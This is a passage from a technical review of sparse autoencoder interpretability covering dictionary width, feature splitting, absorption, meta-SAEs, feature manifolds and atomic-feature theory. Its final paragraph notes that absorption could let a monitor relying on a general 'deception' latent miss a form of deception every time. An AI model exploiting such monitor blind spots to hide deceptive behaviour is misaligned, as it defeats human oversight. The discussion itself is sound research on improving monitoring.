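The threshold can also mistake a combination for something new. If a direction is an equal mix of $k$ directions at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each of them is

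$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

An equal mix of two directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each and just passes the GPT-2 threshold. An equal mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary already has all three directions. At Gemma's threshold of 0.4, equal mixes of up to six directions count as familiar.

Some of the 657 novel latents may therefore be combinations, though the error measurements suggest that most are not. If a dictionary already has latents for the parts of a combination, adding the combination should count those parts twice and increase the error. But adding latents below the threshold tends to reduce the error. This is a tendency across many latents, so it doesn't establish that any particular one is new.

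Direction is also only one way to compare latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists three others: the inputs on which they fire, their effects on the model's output, and their written descriptions. These comparisons can give conflicting results. Bricken and colleagues found two latents, from separately trained copies of the same small model, whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 but whose effects on the next token were negatively correlated across the vocabulary. The difference hardly mattered in this case because both latents strongly promoted the full stop, the token that usually came next.

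In Leask and colleagues' two smallest dictionaries, the similarity of two latents' directions is a good predictor of how similarly they fire. Among pairs with cosine similarity above 0.5, it accounted for 87% of the variation in firing similarity. That supports the 0.7 threshold for GPT-2. The 0.4 threshold for Gemma is below the range they checked, and they tested a different model.

### Taking latents apart

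Leask and colleagues looked for combined latents more directly with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It represents each latent's direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. If the direction for "blue square" is a mix of "blue" and "square", a meta-SAE should be able to separate them.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports and Ireland, but also words starting with R. Those for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Some of these look like parts of the concept, while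 others have more to do with spelling or with words that appear nearby.

To test whether the decompositions made sense in general, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% by chance.

This is well above chance, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong options came from random latents, so "scientists" and "German" would usually be enough to identify Einstein. Choosing between Einstein and four other German physicists would have better tested whether the meta-latents capture what is specific to him. The descriptions may also have leaked some of the answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description from the descriptions and examples of the latents on which the meta-latent was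 active, apparently including the latent under test. The average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents ($49{,}152 \times 4 / 2{,}304$), so the effect is probably small for most, but it could matter for those active on only a few.

The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size (3,072). When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from a dictionary of about that size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are compositions of latents from smaller ones.

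The evidence supports a weaker version of this conclusion. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Treating explained variance as a squared cosine gives the typical reconstruction a cosine similarity of roughly 0.74 with the original direction, which would barely pass the researchers' test for a match. The remaining 45% of the variance might be noise, parts that a larger meta-SAE would find, or whatever distinguishes Einstein from the other people and things that share his meta-latents.

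Ordinary splitting could also produce part of the result. If a "San Francisco" latent splits into eleven narrower ones whose directions all stay close to the original, a meta-SAE would learn the shared direction once because that is more efficient. Its decomposition of each of the eleven would then include "San Francisco", even though no latents had combined. The Einstein latent is better evidence of combination because it draws on several unrelated meta-latents, and no single broad latent could have split into it.

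Latents from smaller dictionaries aren't necessarily more basic, either. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features to describe, it can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. Latents can therefore be mixtures in both small and large dictionaries, and breaking the Einstein latent down into latents from a 3,072-latent dictionary may just replace one mixture with several others.

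If the "Einstein" direction contains a good deal of "scientists" and "German", steering with it also pushes the model towards those broader concepts. An effect of steering may then come from them rather than from anything specific to Einstein.

### Labels and missed cases

Cunningham and colleagues found that average interpretability scores in Pythia-70M were about the same across dictionary sizes, which ranged from half to eight times the number of dimensions in the activation vector. The larger dictionaries also reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they seemed to explain more of the model without being less interpretable.

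The scoring procedure misses much of what changes with width. It excluded any latent that was active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, although larger dictionaries tend to contain more rare latents. The latent also fired strongly on half of the fragments used to score its description. The score therefore mainly measures whether the description fits text on which the latent fires, and provides little information about similar text on which it does not fire.

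Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these missed cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on text similar to the text that usually activates it. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind. The latent's score was the share of new passages on which it fired. They gave GPT-4.1-mini no written description of the latent, so a poor description could not lower the score.

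A low score could still mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written passages that didn't match the examples. To check, the researchers mixed 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples and unrelated text, and asked people to judge them without telling them which was which. People rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents and not from the writing.

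Tian and colleagues scored 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Using a typical latent to search for 1,000 relevant passages would therefore miss 60 to 80 of them with the narrower dictionary and 130 to 150 with the wider one. One known cause of these misses is absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers.

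An easily interpreted latent can still miss most of the relevant text. In one dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Reading only the strongest examples for one of these latents would not reveal the problem.

The decline with width was measured on a selective sample, though. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of the latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The average at the largest width therefore describes only about a fifth of the latents, probably the more common and simpler ones. The decline persisted when the researchers varied the cutoff for shortened examples, and when they reweighted the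 latents so that every dictionary had the same mix of common and rare ones.

Tian and colleagues report that sensitivity also falls with width in a second group of SAEs, which spans seven designs and 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But in their table, average sensitivity after filtering is 0.98 or 0.99 at every width. The evidence for a decline therefore comes mainly from the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries.

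Tian and colleagues also cite SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, as evidence that latents in wider dictionaries are more interpretable. Interpretability can rise while sensitivity falls, because a narrower latent is often easier to describe but activates on fewer examples of the concept. A wide dictionary may therefore be better for finding clear examples of a concept but worse for measuring how often the concept occurs.

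Performance on practical tasks gives no simple rule for choosing a width either. Leask and colleagues tried to predict known properties of text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, from the single best latent in each of their GPT-2 dictionaries. Across eight datasets, accuracy had no consistent relationship with width. They also ablated the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether this impaired detection of that category without affecting the others. On the two datasets they used, wider dictionaries generally did worse, though some did better than the next smaller one.

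## Whether splitting ends at a right dictionary size

As dictionaries grow, they might eventually stop splitting, adding and combining latents. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's "true features". Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical, meaning unique (no other set would do as well), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If canonical units existed, the choice of dictionary size would matter much less, because any large enough dictionary would lead to the same findings.

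The case for canonical units needs four premises:

- Every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a finite stock, and each feature has its own direction.
- Given enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest training loss has exactly one latent per feature.
- Extra latents can't lower the loss any further, so growth stops there.
- Training finds this dictionary or one close to it.

Each of these is open to doubt, and the doubts are easiest to see in a small example.

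### Six parts or nine combinations

Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can hold one latent for each colour and each shape. A dictionary of nine can instead hold one latent for each combination, such as "blue square".

Suppose the colour and shape directions are all at right angles, and a blue square has both properties at strength 1. In the plane of the blue and square directions, it is the vector (1, 1). The six-latent dictionary represents it with two activations of 1, which add up to 2. The nine-latent dictionary has a latent in the same direction as the blue square, (0.71, 0.71), so it uses a single activation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$.

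| Dictionary | Latents | Active per coloured shape | Sum of activations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The dictionary of six parts and the dictionary of nine combinations both reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, so even a tiny L1 penalty favours the combinations. The combinations contain no information that the parts lack, and they don't show that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour. The dictionary with one latent per feature therefore doesn't have the lowest loss.

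The reduction in total activation grows with the number of parts. If the shapes also come in three sizes, a dictionary can use 9 latents for the parts or 27 for the combinations, and the activations add up to 3 or 1.73 respectively. In general, the activations for $k$ parts at strength 1 add up to $k$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{k}$ with one combined latent. The combinations need more latents, though, so a narrow dictionary has to represent the parts separately.

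The result also depends on how training enforces sparsity. If TopK allows two or more active latents per token, neither dictionary has an advantage on these tokens, except that a combined latent leaves a slot free for something else.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" can't both stay

A blue-square latent reduces activation only when the dictionary has spare latents. A similar reduction is possible at a fixed width when one property never occurs without another, as with "labrador" and "dog", the example in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026).

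In a two-dimensional example, the "dog" latent has direction (1, 0) and the "labrador" latent has direction (0, 1). A poodle is the vector (1, 0). A labrador is also a dog, so it is (1, 1) and has a sparsity penalty of 2, the sum of its two activations. If the "labrador" direction tilts slightly towards "dog", to (0.1, 1) scaled to length 1, a labrador can still be reconstructed exactly with activations of 1.005 on the tilted latent and 0.9 on "dog". This lowers the penalty to 1.905. Nothing changes for poodles, because the "labrador" latent is off for them. Further tilting keeps lowering the penalty until the latent points along (1, 1), where the penalty is 1.41 and the "dog" latent no longer fires on labradors.

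This outcome is called feature absorption. With more latents, the dictionary can instead have one for every breed and none for dogs in general, which is called feature splitting. Dorrell treats both as ways of turning nested categories into mutually exclusive ones, which dictionary learning can represent stably.

The general result is a condition that every optimal dictionary has to meet. Let $u_j^{[i]}$ be the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$, divided by that latent's average over all tokens, and let $\theta_{dj}$ be the angle between the decoder directions of latents $d$ and $j$. For every latent $d$,

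$$\bigl(1 - \cos\theta_{dj}\bigr)_{j} \;\in\; \mathrm{conv}\bigl\{\, u^{[i]} : \text{latent } d \text{ is off on token } i \,\bigr\},$$

where conv, the convex hull, is the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. In words, the angles between one latent and the others have to fit the range over which the others vary while it is off. For two latents that are sometimes off together, this comes down to

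$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{i:\ d \text{ off}} u_j^{[i]}.$$

If $d$ is "dog" and $j$ is "labrador", the right-hand side is 0, because "labrador" never fires while "dog" is off. The cosine must then be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. At any other angle, a small adjustment lowers the loss. Independent, sparse properties usually satisfy the condition, because each can be strong while the other is absent.

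If the "labrador" latent also fires on the Canadian region of Labrador, tilting its direction toward "dog" adds a trace of "dog" to the reconstruction there. This error limits the benefit of tilting.

Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, none of 14 million ordered pairs of fairly active latents violated it, nor did any of the larger groups Dorrell tried, which had up to 100 latents. The same dictionary produced 146 violating pairs on activations from layer 4. It also violated the condition on Python code, so a dictionary that looks optimal on one body of text can look badly organised on another. In ordinary prose, one of its latents fires on stray spaces and another on islands and beaches, and the two never fire together. In the code, the islands latent fires only where the stray-space latent does.

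The pairwise test is lenient. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens at a constant strength is at 200 times its average whenever it fires, and the condition never requires more than 2 times. A single stray token can be enough for a pair to pass. The GPT-2 result means that these latents contain no strictly nested pairs, as the theory predicts, but noisy latents would also rarely be strictly nested.

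### Where growth would stop

The condition concerns small adjustments at a fixed width. For unlimited width, Dorrell applies the blue-square calculation to every token. If a token activates two latents with different directions, a new latent that points at the token gives the same reconstruction with less activation. One dictionary with the lowest possible loss therefore has a separate latent for every activation vector. Gao and colleagues had dismissed this dictionary as structureless.

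The dictionary can stop growing sooner if many vectors lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias vector $b$. One latent can cover all the vectors on a ray, a half-line that starts at $b$, so the smallest dictionary with the lowest loss needs only one latent per ray. Vectors within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need no latent, because using one would increase the sparsity penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error. (Dorrell writes the penalty weight as $2\lambda$.) The best position for $b$ depends on the data, and when $\lambda$ is small, it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

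For data along a single line, two latents are enough, one for each direction, and one will do if more than half the data sits at the lowest value. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever fired. A simple test shows whether a dictionary that is already locally optimal could gain from another latent. It could not if

$$\max_i \lVert x^{[i]} - \hat{x}^{[i]} \rVert \le \lambda,$$

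that is, if no vector's reconstruction error is longer than $\lambda$.

It is doubtful that language models produce only a few rays. In the coloured shapes example, $b$ stays at zero if most tokens contain no coloured shape. If each colour and shape can have strength 1 or 2, each combination lies on three rays. Blue squares, for example, lie on the rays through (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The nine combinations then need 27 latents when the penalty is small. If the strengths vary continuously, almost every blue square lies on its own ray, so splitting has no finite stopping point even though there are only six features.

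The GPT-2 dictionary had probably not reached such a size either. On ordinary text, its errors have a standard deviation of about 3 along the direction where they vary most, while $\lambda$ is typically about 2.3 in the same units. Some errors are therefore almost certainly longer than $\lambda$, and more latents would lower the loss.

### Optimal dictionaries and trained ones

Dorrell's theory describes an idealised problem in which every token gets the best possible activations, whereas a real encoder has to compute them in a single pass. The theory also uses the L1 penalty, which many newer designs have dropped. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal.

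Training may not get close to an optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used data made from 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions, some of them nested like "dog" and "labrador". The theory for two nested features predicts that the best dictionary merges them. In 200 training runs, no dictionary merged a pair, and none recovered all 256 features.

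The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with latents that had little to do with the true features. The closest latent to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, while Plascencia required 0.95 for a match. The share of latents active on a sample was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Doubling the training time made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recoveries or merges. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 helped more than any change in penalty or nesting, but it raised the share of recovered features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

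In the version without nesting, about eight features were active at once, which makes it harder than many toy experiments, and Plascencia used only the plain L1 design. Still, these dictionaries had excellent reconstruction and almost none of the right units. So what a particular trained dictionary contains can't be inferred from the optimum, and low reconstruction error is no sign that the dictionary has found the true features.

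### Features that curve

The premise of one direction per feature also has problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as temperature, age, colour and the days of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed gradually too.

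Such a shape is called a feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. If the days of the week form a circle, it isn't clear how many latents that one feature should have.

A dictionary can represent the circle with a small group of latents that together span its plane and fire for every day, or it can tile the circle with latents that each cover a short arc. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 latents on mixtures of known manifolds and found that, even at this fixed width, the kind of representation depended on L0, the number of active latents. With about four active at a time, small groups captured whole manifolds best. With fewer, the manifolds were split among unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, redundant latents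 fired together on each point.

When features lie on a manifold, there may also be no single right dictionary. Two axes describe a circle equally well after any rotation, and a tiling of the circle into arcs can start at any point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why repeated training runs produce different latents. They propose finding groups of latents with related firing patterns and treating each group as the unit. In their synthetic data, this recovered the shapes of the original manifolds even when the dictionary had divided them badly.

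For the question of size, the main worry is that common manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise go to rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn training into a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features don't interfere. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

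$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is present and $N$ is the width. An ordinary feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and a second one brings no benefit. The best allocation then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. This agrees with the finding of Templeton and colleagues that common concepts get latents first.

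A manifold can go on absorbing latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, each additional latent made the arcs shorter and the loss slightly lower, and the improvement continued for dozens of latents. The question is then whether the next latent does more good on a common manifold or on a rare feature that has none. Two exponents settle it in the model:

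$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

A large $\alpha$ means that features quickly become rare as one goes down the list. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly, so there is always something left to gain from another latent. If $D(N)$ is the number of features with at least one latent, then

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \\[2pt] N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

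With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary 100 times as wide finds only about 29 times as many features. As the dictionary widens, the share of latents that find a new feature keeps shrinking towards zero.

This formula assumes that every feature is a manifold, but even a single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all tiled the manifold. An analyst who used the number of latents as a rough count of features would overestimate it by a factor of more than 30.

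Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model, so Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries behave this way. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. They also point out that splitting and tiling would distort the frequencies of latents, so these may be poor evidence of the frequencies of features.

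The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best reason to think that manifolds may be harmless in practice.

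It also differs from the idealised optimum, where every direction would still have its own latent. The encoder is a likely reason. A latent fires when the activation vector reaches far enough along the latent's encoder direction, so a strong input can activate it from a wider angle, which makes narrow arcs hard to maintain. With a threshold of 0.9, a point at distance 1 from the centre must be within 26 degrees of that direction, but a point at distance 2 can be up to 63 degrees away.

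Tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical decoder directions. Few latents had such a close neighbour in the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they examined more closely, the neighbours were all dead. So there is no sign, at least in these dictionaries, that manifolds have taken up most of the latents.

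### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest recent defence of true features. It assumes that a model builds the vector for every input exactly from at most $K$ of $M$ directions, and that no small group of these directions is close to redundant. It proves that if the features also occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents has to use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

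This is consistent with the blue-square example, where nine combined latents describe each input with one active latent instead of two. Combining works there because blue and square always have strength 1, so every blue square is the same vector. If their strengths vary independently, blue squares fill a two-dimensional region, and no finite set of latents can describe them all exactly with one active latent each. Dorrell's one latent per vector is possible only because a training set is finite, and many of those latents would be nearly parallel, which Peng and colleagues rule out.

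Their proof doesn't cover dictionaries with more than $M$ latents and the same limit of $K$. An analyst who doesn't know $M$ could choose a width above it and find other units, even if the theory is correct.

Peng and colleagues prove that while a dictionary is too small, increasing its width lets a nearly optimal dictionary contain more of the true features, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-2}$, a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many features. If frequencies fall more slowly, the guarantee also grows more slowly. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered far more than this minimum.

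The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse descriptions, the median match rate was 1%.

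Peng and colleagues' 70% is the share of a smaller dictionary's latents that remained in larger ones. It is compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding, by stitching, that 43% of a larger dictionary's latents had no match in a smaller one, because a dictionary can keep most of its old latents and still add many new ones. But a latent that persists isn't necessarily atomic, since an equal mixture of two features also passes the 0.7 threshold.

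A more surprising prediction is that broad latents lost to splitting should return in much larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked for a latent for words that begin with "a" in dictionaries trained on Google's Gemini embeddings. With 512 latents, the best match fired on 96% of the test cases that begin with "ab". With 2,048, it fired on only 24% of them, because another latent covered "ab". With 131,072, the figure rose back to 95%, and the dictionary also had separate latents for "ab" and "ap".

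However, the dictionaries differed in active latents per text as well as width, with 32 in the smaller ones and 128 in the largest. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries 128 too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, and they suspect that the penalty in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries was too high.

A theory in which "dog" and "labrador" latents coexist is compatible with Dorrell's proof that they can't, because the two results concern different training objectives. L1 always adds a penalty for firing both latents, whereas TopK adds none for the second latent if the limit on active latents is high enough. What an analyst finds therefore depends on which objective the dictionary was designed for. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-and-child pairs, such as "Music"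 and "Jazz".

The evidence for atomic features shows that many directions are much more stable than the examples of splitting suggest, provided the sparsity limit is right. But it doesn't show how to find the right limit, and it comes from embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next, since most of the work on splitting took place there.

### An ideal number, or a width for each task

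In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that each layer has an ideal number of concepts, $n_{\text{ideal}}$, and that the dictionary should have that many latents. In a smaller dictionary, some concepts are missing or several share a latent, while a larger one has some dead or duplicate latents.

These symptoms can appear together, which makes them a poor guide for tuning the width. Most latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, which suggests it was too large, but it also lacked latents for many London boroughs, which suggests it was too small. Zhang and Wang also give no way to measure $n_{\text{ideal}}$, and their definition of one concept per latent applies only after someone has chosen the level of detail. For the coloured shapes, the ideal number is six if the concepts are colours and shapes, and nine if they are combinations of the two.

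Nor does every concept need a latent to itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs and allow several latents to pick it out by firing together. If each concept can use up to $k$ of $d$ latents, the number of concepts is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j}.$$

Six latents, used singly or in pairs, can represent 6 + 15 = 21 concepts, which is more than the 15 needed for three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations. On this view, a dictionary without a "blue square" latent may not be missing anything.

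Zhang and colleagues also found a limit that a larger dictionary can't remove. The inputs on which a group of ReLU latents all fire always form a convex region, one without dents or holes. If labradors lie in the middle of the other dogs in activation space, no such group can pick out "dogs other than labradors", however finely the dictionary splits "dog".

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise looking for them with other methods and choosing a dictionary width that suits the task. Someone searching for blue squares would want the nine combinations, while someone studying colour would want the six parts. This approach works whether or not true features exist, but findings from dictionaries of different widths can't be combined into a single inventory of what the model represents. Trying several widths and reporting the best result is also risky, because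 such a search can easily produce a good fit, as Openshaw showed with his zones. The final test of a chosen width should therefore use data that wasn't used to choose it.

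## Broad features with gaps

Choosing a dictionary to suit a task works only if the analyst can tell what its latents cover, and absorption makes that hard. A latent that appears to detect words starting with S may fire on most of them but not on "short", because "short" has its own latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

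Ordinary splitting is easier to notice than absorption. In one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Someone reading examples of each would label them correctly, and together the two latents track the letter. After absorption, the broad latent's examples still suggest "starts with S", but they don't show that the latent misses the word "short". The narrow latent's label, "short", doesn't show that it also represents the first letter.

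### How a latent learns an exception

The dog and labrador example showed that a sparsity penalty can favour mixing a broad direction into a narrower one. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result that also covers the encoder, where the exception arises. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $f_1$ the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". The number $\delta$ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

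| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "Short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

The word "short" has both properties, so its vector is $f_1 + f_2$. The first latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1, which gives the reconstruction

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, and other S-words are unaffected. But the activations for "short" add up to $2 - \delta$, so an L1 penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the broad latent is off. (If all decoder directions must have length 1, the total falls only to 1.41, as it did for labradors.)

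Small SAEs trained on four artificial features behaved as the proof predicts. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a narrow feature occurred only together with a broad one, the broad feature's latent stopped firing alongside it. Even when the narrow feature appeared on its own 5% of the time, the broad latent fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because silencing one latent frees a slot for another.

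### The first-letter experiment

To measure absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a question with an answer that anyone can check: which letter does a token start with? They gave Gemma 2 2B two worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and took the activation vector at "dog". The test then has four steps:

1. Train a probe for each letter, a supervised logistic regression on the whole activation vector. Its weights give a direction for "starts with S".
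2. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, which fits a logistic regression to only $k$ latents. If one more latent raises the F1 score by over 0.03, count it as part of a split. F1 combines precision (how many of the firings are correct) with recall (how many of the correct cases fire).
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
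4. On these tokens, estimate how much ablating each active latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter relative to the others. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect is at least 1 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The second step excludes ordinary splits from the count, because the lowercase and uppercase latents both qualify as main latents.

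In one dictionary for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, the main S latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

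Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption rose with width and with sparsity. The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but no dictionary matched the probes. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the test ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorption. The test also fails after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

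Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the test on 36 other dictionaries for layer 12 of the same model. They also used a simpler measure, the share of a letter's tokens on which a narrow latent fires but no main latent does. The table gives this share for four TopK dictionaries, along with the performance of the first main latent, averaged over letters.

| Latents | L0 | Precision | F1 | Only a narrow latent fires |
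|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 2% |
| 65,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 35% |
| 65,000 | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 4% |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |

At an L0 of 40, widening the dictionary raises the share of gaps from 2% to 35%. Raising the wider dictionary's L0 to 640 removes the gaps, but the main latent then fires on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so it isn't usable as a letter latent. The narrower dictionary at an L0 of 40 also has few gaps, and it does have a usable letter latent, even though the average latent fires on about the same number of tokens in both dictionaries by the earlier formula.

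A low absorption rate can also be misleading. The rate never exceeded 7.8% in the ReLU dictionaries, but in the sparsest of these the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. No other latent had taken over the remaining tokens, so the test didn't count these misses as absorption. Studies that report absorption should therefore also report recall.

The absorption rate also depends on how it is averaged. In the dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, it was 41% over all tokens but at most 32% when averaged over the 26 letters, so letters with many tokens must have had higher rates. Both figures count each vocabulary entry once. In running text, common words count for more and are more likely to have their own latents, so the share of missed words could be higher.

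### Claims of absence

A constructed example shows how gaps can change a finding. A news text and a technical manual have 10,000 tokens each. The news text contains 1,000 S-words, of which 450 are "said", and the manual contains 800, of which 90 are "said". The S latent in dictionary A fails to fire on a random 5% of S-words. The S latent in dictionary B fails to fire only on "said", which has its own latent. Neither S latent fires on non-S-words.

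| | News | Manual | Recall over both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual S-words | 1,000 | 800 | |
| Firings in dictionary A | 950 | 760 | 95% |
| Firings in dictionary B | 550 | 710 | 70% |

An analyst would probably label both latents "starts with S". With dictionary A, they would correctly report that S-words are more common in the news text, but with dictionary B, they would report the opposite.

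The gap is an even bigger problem for claims such as "the feature did not fire, so the concept was not present". If a latent missed each S-word independently with a probability of 30%, it would miss ten in a row only about six times in a million. But the latent in dictionary B misses "said" every time, so collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't make the claim any safer.

Chanin and colleagues worry about this for latents that track bias or deceptive behaviour. If a common form of deception had its own latent, a monitor that checked only the general deception latent could miss that form every time. Their measurements concern spelling, so they don't show how often this would happen with deception.

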